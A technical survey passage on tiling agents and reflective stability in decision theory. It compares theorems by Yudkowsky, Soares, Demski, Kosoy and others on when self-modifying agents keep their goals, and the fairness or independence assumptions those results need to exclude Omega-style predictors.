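The leader can work out the overall lottery that each candidate would produce, so the choice of a successor is itself a scenario. If one candidate would produce the same results as the leader in every scenario, a reflectively stable leader picks that candidate, or at least ends up with the same overall lottery.

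The leader that likes values close to 12 is not stable. Suppose two scenarios are equally likely, one offering 10 or 20 and the other offering 2 or 4. The leader would take the 10 and the 4, for an average of 7. But a candidate who would take the 20 and the 4 averages 12, so the leader appoints someone who behaves differently.

The theorem states that a consequentialist is reflectively stable if and only if it maximizes expected utility. The proof begins by showing that a stable leader cannot turn down a trade in one scenario and the reverse trade in another. Consider a leader that always picks the first action. It keeps bread when the list is "bread, chocolate" and keeps chocolate when the list is "chocolate, bread". Now compare two successions:

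- The two lists are equally likely. A candidate who behaves like the leader would get bread half the time and chocolate half the time. The other candidate would always take bread.
- The list "bread, chocolate" is as likely as a list that offers only bread. A candidate who behaves like the leader would always get bread. The other candidate would take chocolate where possible, and so would get each half the time.

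If the half-and-half candidate comes first on both occasions, the leader faces the same choice twice, between half-and-half and all bread. To be stable, it would have to choose half-and-half in one succession and all bread in the other. But a consequentialist must make the same choice when it faces the same list, so this leader cannot be stable.

The rest of this half of the proof is geometry. With three possible outcomes, each lottery is a point in a triangle. An arrow runs from the lottery the leader chooses to each lottery it could have had instead. The bread and chocolate argument shows that no arrow occurs together with its reverse, whether in the same scenario or in different ones. A standard theorem about convex sets then gives a line with all the arrows on one side or along it. The leader always chooses a lottery as far as possible in the direction that points away from the arrows.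 How far each outcome lies in this direction serves as its utility, and further directions break any ties.

The proof must also show that every agent that maximizes expected utility is stable. In each scenario s, a candidate who behaves like the leader does at least as well by the leader's utility function as any other candidate. If p_s is the probability of the scenario, then

Σ p_s E[U | same behaviour, s] ≥ Σ p_s E[U | other behaviour, s].

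This step is valid because each p_s is the same on both sides. The post guarantees this in its description of the setup with the bracketed words "independent of the chosen successor".

Suppose a rich scenario and a poor one are equally likely. The leader's utility function assigns 10 to a successor with the leader's goal in the rich scenario and 1 in the poor one. It assigns 8 and 0 to a successor with a different goal. Omega then guarantees the rich scenario to the successor with the different goal.

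| Successor | Rich scenario | Poor scenario | Average with equal chances | Average with Omega's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same goal | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Different goal | 8 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

The successor with the leader's goal is better in both scenarios, but the leader now prefers the successor with a different goal. Omega doesn't need to guarantee that successor the rich scenario. If the successor gets it with probability p, the leader prefers that successor when 8p is more than 5.5, or p is more than about 0.69.

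The leader cannot protect its goal by ignoring Omega's favour, because a consequentialist responds only to the overall lottery for each candidate. It treats a successor worth 8 because Omega favours it the same as one worth 8 because it chooses well. The proof relied on this limitation when the leader could not tell the two bread and chocolate successions apart.

Without the five words, half of the theorem would still hold. A leader that was stable in every succession, including those where Omega interferes, would still have to maximize expected utility. But for any leader that maximizes expected utility, one could describe an Omega that favours a different successor, so no consequentialist would be stable.

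As with modification independence, whether the restriction excludes Newcomb's problem depends on how one models the problem. If the opaque box being full and its being empty are two separate scenarios, the leader would take both boxes but would prefer a successor that takes only the opaque box, because Omega's scan of the successor affects which scenario arises. If the whole problem is a single scenario, with lotteries calculated as EDT does, the leader would take only the opaque box itself and would have no reason to appoint anyone different. Using a single scenario does not help with the rich and poor scenarios, because Omega's guarantee there depends on who the successor is, regardless of what the successor does.

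The setup also prevents the leader from caring who succeeds it. The theorem requires stability in every possible succession, and for any action and any outcome, there is a succession in which that action leads to that outcome. An outcome therefore cannot specify which candidate the leader picked, because in some succession the leader would have to reach that outcome by picking someone else.

The post's author hopes that something like the theorem applies to thinking. A person who settles on a plan in the morning is in effect choosing the agent who will act in the afternoon, after new information has come in. The author admits that the independence assumption fits this case badly, because thinking helps people predict what they will observe. A further problem arises if other people can tell what someone is thinking, because that person's plan can then affect which scenario they face. In Parfit's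 desert case, a stranger who plans to keep the $100 may blush, and the driver may leave.

### A maximizer that chooses its next program

*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* states its fairness assumption openly. The agent in this post takes an action at each step and also outputs the program that will act at the next step. It picks the combination with the highest expected utility, given that it picks it, as an EDT agent would. The post argues that an agent like this will install another expected utility maximizer at every step, forever, if ties go to the maximizer and four assumptions hold throughout:

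- The expected utility of "I take an action" equals the expected utility of the action the agent actually takes.
- The environment is fair. An action and a choice of successor are worth the same whether the maximizer or some other program makes them.
- The agent can work out what any program it might install would do next, and can do the same thing itself.
- The agent trusts the estimates it will make later, even when it takes for granted what it will choose later.

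The proof is by contradiction, starting from the assumption that installing some other program, B, would be worth more than installing a maximizer. The maximizer could work out B's next move and copy it, along with B's choice of successor. Fairness means the move would be worth as much coming from the maximizer as from B. The maximizer picks the best option it can find, so by its own later estimate it does at least as well as B. The present agent trusts that estimate, so it expects at least as much from the maximizer as from B, which contradicts the assumption.

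A version of matching pennies violates the fairness assumption. A predictor guesses whether the agent will choose heads or tails, and the agent receives 1 if the guess is wrong and 0 if it is right. The predictor guesses by running a copy of the original maximizer. While the agent keeps its code, it always makes the same choice as the copy, so it receives 0 in every round. If it installed a program that works out what the copy will choose and does the opposite, it would receive 1 in every round. This gain depends on the predictor continuing to run the old code, because a predictor that ran whichever program the agent had installed would beat the new program too.

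A CDT agent also violates the assumption about "I take an action" when it plays matching pennies against a good predictor. It keeps losing, and each time it notices that the other choice would have won. It learns to choose at random, and expects 0.5 from heads and 0.5 from tails. But it expects 0 from "I take an action", because it has lost every time it acted. An EDT agent satisfies the assumption because it expects 0 from heads, from tails and from acting at all. One commenter pointed out that an ordinary reinforcement learner would also avoid the problem, because it would come to believe that its own choice causes the predictor's guess.

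A fair environment can still give the agent a reason to change. The post describes one that rewards the agent for performing the "hamster dance". The agent is fairly sure that it remembers the steps, and it could install a program that certainly knows them. Suppose the reward is 100 and the agent is 90% sure of its memory. Dancing from memory then has an expected reward of 90, and installing the program has an expected reward of 100, so the agent gives up its own way of choosing, even though the environment rewards only the dance. If the agent could work out the program's next move, it could copy the move and remain a maximizer. The proof therefore needs the assumption about copying other programs.

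### Does fairness follow from the definition of utility?

A commenter on the post objected that the fairness assumption was redundant. The post defines utility as a function of the sequence of actions, so the same actions must lead to the same utility whoever takes them, and this seems to be all that fairness requires.

The author replied with the example of the predictor that runs a copy of the maximizer. The copy is a fixed part of the environment, and the score depends only on the actions fed in. But the expected value of heads drops sharply once the agent assumes the maximizer will choose heads, because the copy will then choose heads too.

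The commenter accepted this and restated the assumption. The agent doesn't know the utility of a sequence of actions in advance, so the function assigns each sequence an uncertain quantity. Fairness requires that this quantity be uncorrelated with certain facts about what programs choose. In matching pennies, heads is worth either 0 or 1, and the copy's code already determines which. The agent is uncertain because it hasn't yet worked out what the copy will do, and working that out is the same as working out what it will do itself.

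The point is correct, and it also applies to other theorems that let the environment respond only to actions. This game of matching pennies is action-determined by Yudkowsky's definition, since anyone who plays heads in a given round receives the same amount, but the maximizer still gains by rewriting itself. A theorem restricted to action-determined problems must therefore also exclude environments that contain a copy of the agent, or assume that the agent cannot be uncertain about what the copy will do.

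An earlier tiling result for logical inductors has a similar gap. The agent chooses between two actions on every turn, and a known formula assigns a utility to each infinite sequence of actions. In the long run, the agent expects its own choices over any fixed number of turns to yield at least as much utility as any list of actions it can easily compute. The proof assumes that the agent's utility estimate for "whatever I choose" approaches its estimate for the action it does choose. This assumption fails in an environment that simulates the agent and penalizes whichever action it takes. The agent's estimates then settle at about 0.5 for each action, but it expects 0 from "whatever I choose".

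The formula itself also excludes predictors whose guesses vary with the agent's choice. It lets the agent go back and recalculate what any other sequence of actions would have earned, but it holds every prediction about the agent fixed. The agent therefore learns to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. This exclusion follows from what the formula takes as its input, so there is no separate assumption for it.

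*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* reviews the obstacles to that earlier result and concludes that the problem of environments that penalize a particular kind of agent can't really be fixed. An agent in such an environment can gain by changing, so a better proof would not help.

The post's proof is less secure than its discussion of fairness. The proof requires exact equalities, which logical inductors satisfy only in the limit. It also fails if the agent sometimes tries actions at random, but without those trials, the agent's estimates for actions it never takes can become nonsensical. In the discussion, the author also became less confident that the assumption about trusting later estimates holds for everything the agent might take for granted.

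### Agents that act only on proofs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper, which introduced tiling agents, approaches self-modification through logic. Its agents reason in a mathematical theory, T, and take an action only if they can prove it is safe, meaning that it will either achieve their goal or change nothing important.

A successor that follows the same rule ought to be acceptable to its parent. The parent doesn't know which actions the successor will take, but it knows that the successor will have a proof in T that each one is safe. To approve the successor, the parent has to infer "this action is safe" from "T proves that this action is safe".

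Löb's theorem, which also explains why two copies of DUPOC cooperate, blocks this step. By the theorem, an agent that reasons in T can endorse a proof of a statement in advance only if it could have proved the statement anyway. If the agent could endorse all of T's proofs in advance, T would prove every statement, including false ones. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls the resulting inability to trust a successor the "Löbian obstacle".

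The parent could safely trust a successor that reasons in a weaker theory, but each generation would then be a weaker reasoner than the one before, and eventually an agent could no longer trust its successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two technical ways round this, though neither is a plausible way for a real agent to think. The first uses an endless series of theories. An agent using one theory trusts a successor using the next on condition that a particular number does not encode a contradiction in some stronger theory, such as standard set theory. The agent can check this condition for any given number but cannot prove it for all numbers at once. However, these agents conclude that standard set theory does contain a contradiction. The second solution introduces an unknown number k, which falls by one with each generation. The agent can trust its successor as long as k is above zero,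 and k can be as large as one likes, but the agent never learns its value.

The environment in these proofs can respond to an agent's code. Before building a successor, the parent must also prove that nothing important happens if the successor takes no action. Suppose Omega would do serious damage on finding a certain program installed, even if the program did nothing. The statement is then false for that program, and a parent that reasons correctly cannot approve the program. The paper does not assume that the whole world is free of such inspectors. Its goal is for agents to regard themselves as part of the world, with no special boundary around their code, and it leaves the parent to prove that a particular successor will cause no trouble merely by existing.

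The proof shows that a parent agent may build a similar successor, but it leaves open whether the parent would also build a different one, so an offer from Omega does not refute the result either. If Omega promises to achieve the agent's goal in return for a different successor, the agent may be able to prove that accepting is safe, and may then accept. This agent resembles the satisficer that Yudkowsky calls reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable.

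Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he did not prove a tiling theorem for such agents. The later theorems about expected utility avoid the obstacle by using probabilistic reasoning, but they are meant to show that an agent would not prefer any change, which requires restricting what Omega can offer.

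### Which arrows may lead out of the agent?

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) continued the work on proof-based agents, using a framework from Orseau and Ring in which the agent is part of its environment, so later versions of the agent are ordinary objects in the world. Fallenstein and Soares found that such an agent can put off an important task forever if it trusts its later versions too readily, because it can always prove that a later version will do it.

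*Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) translates one of their proofs into diagrams in which an arrow from one node to another means that the first can influence the second. The agent is a node, with an arrow coming in from its observation and arrows going out to whatever its action affects. It can build a successor if one of the outgoing arrows leads to another agent node.

The agent has a fallback policy, which it follows unless it finds something else that it can prove to be at least as good. To take action a after observation o, it needs a proof that

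E[U | o, do(a)] ≥ E[U | o, do(fallback)].

The symbol "do" means setting the action by hand and following the arrows forward, leaving everything earlier unchanged. CDT evaluates actions this way.

If the action builds a successor, the agent can find the proof it needs by first proving four things:

- The successor also departs from its own fallback policy only when it has a proof that doing so is at least as good.
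- The successor's fallback policy is at least as good as the agent's.
- The successor's proofs are reliable.
- The action really does install the successor.

The proof does not restrict the arrows that lead forward from the agent's action. Installing a program is an action, so if somebody later reads the program and reacts to it, that reaction is an effect of the action. The comparison between the two fallback policies includes such effects, because it evaluates the successor's fallback in a world where the agent has already installed the successor.

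Soares also allows for installations that fail, for example because of cosmic rays or because another agent is trying to control the same node. Suppose the agent's own fallback is worth 70 paperclips and the successor's is worth 79. Installation succeeds with probability 0.9, and failure leaves 20 paperclips. Trying to install the successor is then worth at least 0.9 × 79 + 0.1 × 20 = 73.1 paperclips, so the agent can approve it. If Omega destroys ten paperclips whenever it finds the new program, this lower bound falls to 0.9 × 69 + 0.1 × 20 = 64.1, and the agent can no longer approve the successor by this argument. The calculation includes Omega's penalty instead of assuming that Omega is absent.

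The graph has no arrow from the agent's program. Soares defines an agent as the function that turns its observation into an action, and this function is not a node in the graph. A predictor that studied the program before the agent acted can appear only as part of the background, and the "do" symbol holds its prediction fixed while the agent compares actions.

The theorem can nevertheless hold in a world that contains Newcomb's problem, because its guarantee is weak. Suppose doing nothing is worth $0, and Omega, which is right 99% of the time, will scan the successor after the agent has installed it. The agent can then approve a successor that takes both boxes, which is worth $11,000. A successor that takes only the opaque box would be worth $990,000, but the theorem doesn't require the agent to look for the best program. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had already noticed this weakness in agents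 that only improve on a fallback. In their example, an agent must protect humanity from an asteroid, and its fallback is to do nothing. If the first improvement it finds would save 1,000 people and then shut it down, it takes that action and loses the chance to save billions.

Soares shows that one can draw such a graph for Botworld, a simulated grid where robots run programs. Each robot's node has arrows to the events and robots in its own square and the eight squares around it. The node includes the state of the robot's processor, so the arrows would allow its neighbours to respond to its program as well as its movements. A robot that knows the rules well enough can still prove that it will successfully program a nearby robot.

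### Where each exclusion appears

| Theorem | What it preserves | What it excludes | Where the exclusion appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everitt and colleagues, on realistic agents | Behaviour that is optimal by the original utility function | Observations and utilities that depend on self-modifications | An explicit assumption, modification independence |
| Demski and colleagues, on UDT 1.1 | A lack of any strict preference for self-modification | Different results for policies with the same effective policy | An explicit assumption, Policy Fairness |
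| *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* | The results the leader would have produced | Successors that affect which scenario arises | Five words in the description of the setup |
| *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* | Expected utility maximization at every step | Actions that are worth less when the maximizer chooses them | One of four explicit assumptions |
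| The earlier result on logical inductors | Trust in the agent's own choices over a fixed number of turns, in the long run | Environments that penalize whatever the agent chooses, and predictors whose guesses vary with the choice | An assumption about the agent's estimates, and the definition of utility |
| Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, on proof-based agents | Permission to build a successor that follows the same rule | Successors that make a difference without acting | A statement that the parent must prove about each successor |
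| Soares, on causal graphs | Permission to build a successor with the same utility function and an equally good fallback | Any influence of the agent's choice on earlier predictions | The "do" symbol, and the lack of a node for the agent's program |

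## Can the condition be weakened or removed?

A theorem about stable self-modification can allow small rewards for changing, but it must limit them, because any agent that judges its successors only by their effects would do better in some possible environment by becoming a different agent.

### Every design has an environment that defeats it

Let D be any design for an agent that wants paperclips, and suppose D would make 100 paperclips if nobody interfered. Omega inspects the program running in the morning, and if it isn't D, Omega locks 101 finished paperclips in a vault that the successor cannot open. The world then has 101 paperclips even if the successor does nothing, so D replaces itself.

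Omega inspects the agent after the change, so the argument works equally well against CDT, EDT and UDT. It also works against a theorem about goals, decision rules or code, because Omega can check whichever of these is supposed to persist. A reward fails only if the agent's utility function has a maximum that the agent already expects to reach. Omega can instead threaten to destroy everything such an agent values unless it changes.

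An agent can avoid the argument's conclusion only if its predictions ignore its own self-modifications or if, like Ring and Orseau's survival agent, it values its present code more than anything Omega could provide.

The argument shows that every design has some bad environment, but not that any single environment is bad for every design. In the environment that is bad for D, an agent that has changed from D into something else has no reason to change again, because Omega rewards every design except D. A design may therefore be stable everywhere it is likely to be used.

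### How much can a small payment do?

The informal stability proof has a hidden step, which assumes that a utility function affects the number of paperclips only through the successor's policy. Suppose this is only roughly true. Let E[U | π] be the number of paperclips policy π would produce if nobody responded to the utility function itself, and suppose that for every utility function W and every policy π,

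|E[U | W, π] − E[U | π]| ≤ ε.

The proof then becomes

E[U | W, π_W] ≤ E[U | π_W] + ε ≤ E[U | π_U] + ε ≤ E[U | U, π_U] + 2ε.

The first step allows for a reward of up to ε for installing W, and the last allows for a penalty of up to ε for keeping U, so the agent can gain at most 2ε by changing its goal. It gains the full 2ε only if installing W would bring the largest reward, keeping U would bring the largest penalty, and acting on W would satisfy U as well as acting on U does. If nobody penalizes keeping U, the limit is ε.

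With ε = 5, an agent with 100 units of matter refuses any successor that would turn more than 10 of them into staples. Effects that recur every day add up, but discounting keeps the total finite. In the factory example with γ = 0.9, an inspector that can shift each day's utility by at most 0.01 can shift the total by at most 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1. Changing goals can then gain at most 0.2, compared with a total of 7.9 for the old program.

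The proof for UDT 1.1 uses Policy Fairness only once, so relaxing the condition weakens its result less. If policies with the same effective policy never differ in value by more than ε, a self-modifying policy can beat its effective policy by at most ε.

The bound has to hold for the agent's beliefs at the moment it chooses. An agent that believes it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of receiving 900 units for installing W expects the offer to add at most 0.9 paperclips. When Omega arrives with the offer, that figure rises to 900.

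The bound also doesn't limit how much the original goal can lose over several changes. Suppose Omega adds two paperclips to the vault if the agent installs a W that counts each paperclip as 1 and each staple as 0.99. The successor would still make 100 paperclips, so the agent expects 102 and accepts. Omega then offers two more paperclips if the successor switches to wanting only staples. By W, refusing is worth 102 and accepting is worth 99 + 4 = 103, so the successor accepts. The world ends up with 100 staples and four paperclips, although each change gained at most two units by the standard of the agent that made it.

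### The weakest condition that works

One could try to assume only what the conclusion requires. Compare two quantities for each possible goal W:

payment = E[U | W, π_W] − E[U | U, π_W]

loss = E[U | U, π_U] − E[U | U, π_W]

The payment is what the agent gains from having W installed, given that its successor follows π_W. The loss is what the agent gives up if its successor follows π_W instead of π_U. When Omega offers 900 units for adopting the goal of an even split between paperclips and staples, the payment is 500 − 50 = 450 paperclips and the loss is 100 − 50 = 50. The agent changes its goal because the payment exceeds the loss.

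If the payment never exceeds the loss, the agent never gains by changing. No weaker condition is enough, because adding E[U | U, π_W] to both sides of "payment ≤ loss" gives

E[U | W, π_W] ≤ E[U | U, π_U],

which is the conclusion itself. A theorem with this assumption would be true but nearly empty. To check the assumption, one would have to work out whether the agent would gain from each possible goal, and anyone who had done that would not need the theorem. Demski and colleagues make a similar complaint about their own Policy Coordination assumption.

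A useful proof therefore has to assume more than is strictly necessary. Modification independence rules out even rewards too small to change the agent's decision. But a designer can look for evidence that this assumption holds without predicting the agent's choices, for instance by checking whether anyone outside can read the agent's code.

A cap on a predictor's rewards is easier to satisfy than a ban, but it gives only an approximate result, because a reward just under the cap could still lead an agent to make a small enough change to its goal.

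### Problems that look only at decisions

Even if payoffs depend only on what agents choose, there may be no decision theory that never needs replacing. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, gives a recipe for defeating any theory under this restriction. Call the theory XDT. An agent can take a transparent box containing $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. The agent knows that the opaque box is empty if XDT permits taking it in this problem and contains $2,000 if XDT forbids it.

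If XDT recommends the transparent box, its followers get $1,000 when they could have had $2,000. If it recommends the opaque box, they get nothing when they could have had $1,000. If it permits either, the opaque box is empty, and someone who always takes the transparent box does at least as well as any follower of XDT.

The boxes hold the same amounts for everyone, so a defender of XDT cannot argue, as Joyce's Rachel does in Newcomb's problem, that the richer people had better options. Whoever fills the boxes only has to compute what XDT recommends, not predict what the player will do.

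An XDT agent that expected this problem would gain by adopting a rival theory. This doesn't contradict the theorem that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself, because the theorem assumes Policy Fairness, which fails here. Suppose Omega fills the opaque box according to what the agent's policy says to do in front of the boxes, and soldering would force the agent to take the opaque box whatever its policy says. The policy "solder; take the transparent box" then yields $2,000. Its effective policy, "pretend to solder; take the opaque box", yields nothing, because Omega leaves the opaque box empty when the policy says to take it. Policy Fairness therefore requires more than that the payoff depend only on the final action.

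Skalse considers several replies. One is to exclude the problem as unfair, but this requires a principle for doing so, and the problem can be won and does not directly penalize anyone for following XDT. Another is that followers of different theories face different problems. They see the same boxes, but if they know which theory they follow, they have different beliefs about what they will do, and so about what each choice would bring. This reply may work, but it also means that followers of CDT and EDT who know their own theories face different versions of Newcomb's problem, which makes their winnings hard to compare. A defender could also say that XDT is right to take the $1,000, since its followers would get nothing if it recommended the other box. But a rival theory that takes the $2,000 is surely right too, so the rational choice would depend on which theory a person already follows.

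Older examples of this kind are the "problematic problems" for timeless decision theory (TDT), a forerunner of FDT in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of every copy of its reasoning. In one, Omega fills the boxes in Newcomb's problem by simulating a TDT agent, whoever the player is. The simulated agent takes one box, so Omega puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box. A TDT player assumes its choice will match the simulation's, so it also takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A CDT player takes both and gets $1,001,000.

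In another, Omega puts $1,000,000 in whichever of ten boxes a TDT agent is least likely to pick, and breaks ties in favour of the lowest number. The TDT agent does best by choosing at random, which gives it a 10% chance of getting the money. All ten boxes are then tied, so the money is in box 1, and a CDT agent can work this out and take it.

Whether a TDT agent would gain by modifying itself in advance depends on when Omega copies it. If the simulated agent makes the same modification, it takes both boxes too, and the player gets only $1,000.

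The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy described the same version of Newcomb's problem for UDT and concluded that a UDT agent would rewrite itself. Kosoy attributed this to the way UDT identifies an agent by its source code alone, and suggested using its origin as well. A programmer who knows that Omega will simulate some fixed theory cannot change the simulation by building a different agent, so an agent that reasons from the programmer's position takes both boxes. If Omega simulates this improved theory, the opaque box is empty and agents that follow the theory get only $1,000. No other agent would get more, so they have no reason to rewrite themselves.

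Kosoy also discussed a "diagonal" problem, in which Omega works out what XDT would choose and penalizes any agent that makes the same choice. If XDT's choice is predictable, its followers always incur the penalty, while other agents can avoid it. Kosoy proposed letting XDT choose at random. With ten options and a penalty of ten paperclips, a random chooser matches Omega's simulation of XDT one time in ten and loses one paperclip on average, the same as an agent that always picks the third option.

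Choosing at random doesn't protect an agent if Omega responds to the agent's probabilities. In the ten-box problem, if the agent spreads its choice evenly over the boxes, everyone else can work out where the money is. Omega could also penalize any agent whose measured probabilities match XDT's. Kosoy replied that an agent and its copies could share a random password hidden from Omega. A critic objected that this defeats the purpose of having a predictor. The password does limit what Omega can know, but it still allows Newcomb's problem, because an agent that takes one box has no reason to hide its choice.

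### "Evil" problems in provability logic

These arguments describe theories that refer to themselves. Provability logic, the logic of statements about what a mathematical theory can prove, shows that such descriptions make sense for one class of agents. It represents both the agent and its world as formulas, and the agent chooses by looking for proofs about each action's consequences.

For any decision theory T of this kind, one can define an "evil" problem that computes what T would do in that same problem. An agent gets the second-best outcome if it takes that action and the best outcome if it takes any other. A standard theorem about self-referring formulas guarantees that the problem is well defined. The problem is also provably fair, meaning that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. Therefore, no theory in this class does best on every fair problem.

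A version of UDT nevertheless comes close. For every problem that is provably fair in this sense, adding some finite set of true axioms to those UDT reasons with lets it get the best available outcome. The simplest axioms to add state which outcome follows from each action. UDT then proves that some action leads to the best outcome and takes that action.

The two results are compatible because the extra axioms differ from problem to problem, and each strengthened version of UDT has its own evil problem. An agent that lost to a rival on an evil problem would have done as well as the rival if it had been told what its unmodified self would choose. It can therefore lose because it lacks a fact that the rival had time to work out. This is somewhat reassuring about UDT as a theory, but an agent that cannot obtain the fact still has a reason to become the rival.

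The positive result covers worlds that run the agent and respond to its action, but not worlds that predict the agent by proof. Suppose one world gives a good outcome only if it is provable that the agent takes action a, and another only if it is provable that the agent does not. In each world, some agent succeeds by always acting the same way, but no agent in this class succeeds in both. Such an agent can tell the worlds apart only by what is provable. If its axioms were contradictory, everything would be provable and it would act the same way in both. Proving that it acts differently in the two worlds would therefore prove the axioms consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for a consistent theory of this strength.

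### Agents that learn by trial and error

An agent that learns from experience changes its own policy without comparing possible successors. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens to such agents when the environment responds to their policy. It defines a Newcomblike decision process, in which the next state and the reward may depend on the agent's policy, including the probability of each action, as well as on its current state and action. The paper's example is a self-driving car that learns to drive carefully. Once other drivers know that cars of this type rarely take risks, they cut in front of these cars more often.

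The agents in the paper estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, Omega sees the probability p with which the agent takes one box, and fills the opaque box with that probability. Taking one box has an expected reward of 10p, and taking both has an expected reward of 10p + 5. The average reward is therefore

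p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

The best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10. But at every value of p, taking both looks better by 5. An agent that keeps trying both actions therefore cannot settle on taking one box. If it settles at all, it takes both and earns 5.

A general theorem shows that such an agent can converge only to a ratifiable policy, one whose actions are all the best available given that the policy is in place. If another action were better, the agent's estimates would eventually reflect this and it would move away from the policy. The theorem assumes that the agent's estimates become accurate and that the probability of it choosing the apparently best action approaches 1. If the agent stops exploring, the actions it does take need only be as good as each other. It could then settle on taking one box because it no longer tries taking both.

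A ratifiable policy is stable in a narrower sense than the one in the self-modification theorems. The agent that ends up taking both boxes sees no better action. But if it could choose its successor before learning began, it would install a program that always takes one box and earn twice as much.

Some agents never converge on a policy. In a version of Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also the best policy. An agent that nearly always picks whichever city currently looks better cannot converge to an even split. Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three actions in which even agents that change their choice probabilities more gradually almost surely fail to converge. In their experiments with rock-paper-scissors, where the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning and the opponent copies the agent's probabilities,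 agents kept cycling between the actions. They conjecture, but have not proved, that the cycling never stops.

A ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds continuously, meaning that a small change in the agent's probabilities has only a small effect. Omega can still respond to the agent's policy under this assumption, but not abruptly. This excludes the Omega that breaks ties between ten boxes, because a tiny change in probabilities can move the whole $1,000,000 from one box to another. Bell and colleagues think continuity is often realistic, because an observer may be able to estimate an agent's probabilities only by watching samples of its behaviour.

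### Predictions that the agent can contradict

Infra-Bayesianism, a framework that grew out of Kosoy's research, aims to let a learner find the best policy even when predictors are present. The online series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* explains that such an agent can use a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent chooses the policy whose worst-case result is best.

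One post in the series, *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, applies this to a perfect predictor, Omega. The agent starts out completely uncertain which policy Omega has predicted. If the agent's action contradicts a possible prediction, that possibility ends and counts as no loss, so it cannot be the worst case. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box contradicts the prediction that the agent would take both. That leaves only the possibility that Omega predicted one box, in which the agent gets $1,000,000. By the same reasoning, taking both boxes yields only $1,000, so the agent takes one.

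This method fails in a version where both boxes are transparent and Omega fills the second box only if it predicts that the agent would take just that box if it saw it full. If Omega wrongly predicts that the agent would take both, it leaves the second box empty, so the agent never sees it full and cannot contradict the prediction. The worst case is therefore an empty box, whatever the agent would have done with a full one. An agent that takes both boxes when the second is empty is sure of $1,000, and it has no reason to prefer one box over two when the second is full.

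A condition called pseudocausality excludes this failure. Roughly, it requires that following the best policy has some chance of contradicting any wrong prediction that would make that policy do worse than it should. Counterfactual mugging satisfies it. If Omega wrongly predicts that the agent would refuse to pay, the coin still lands heads half the time, and the agent then contradicts the prediction by paying. When pseudocausality holds and the agent faces the problem repeatedly, the post's theorem links the best policy in the infra-Bayesian model to the best policy in the original problem.

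A little noise can give the agent the missing chance to contradict a wrong prediction. Suppose Omega fills the transparent box by mistake 1% of the time when it predicts that the agent would take both boxes. An agent that takes only the full box then has a 1% chance per round of contradicting that prediction. If Omega made the prediction in 500 rounds, the possibility that it predicts wrongly in this way would keep only 0.99^500 of its original weight, or about 0.7%. After a single round it would still keep 99%, so the repair needs many rounds.

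Researchers have built a first working infra-Bayesian learner for simple problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state, and it takes one box in Newcomb's problem. But pseudocausality relaxes only the restriction on predictors. The post defines a problem as a rule that determines the next observation from the agent's policy and past observations. Omega's offer of 900 units for a new utility function does not fit, because two agents with the same policy would receive different amounts of matter.
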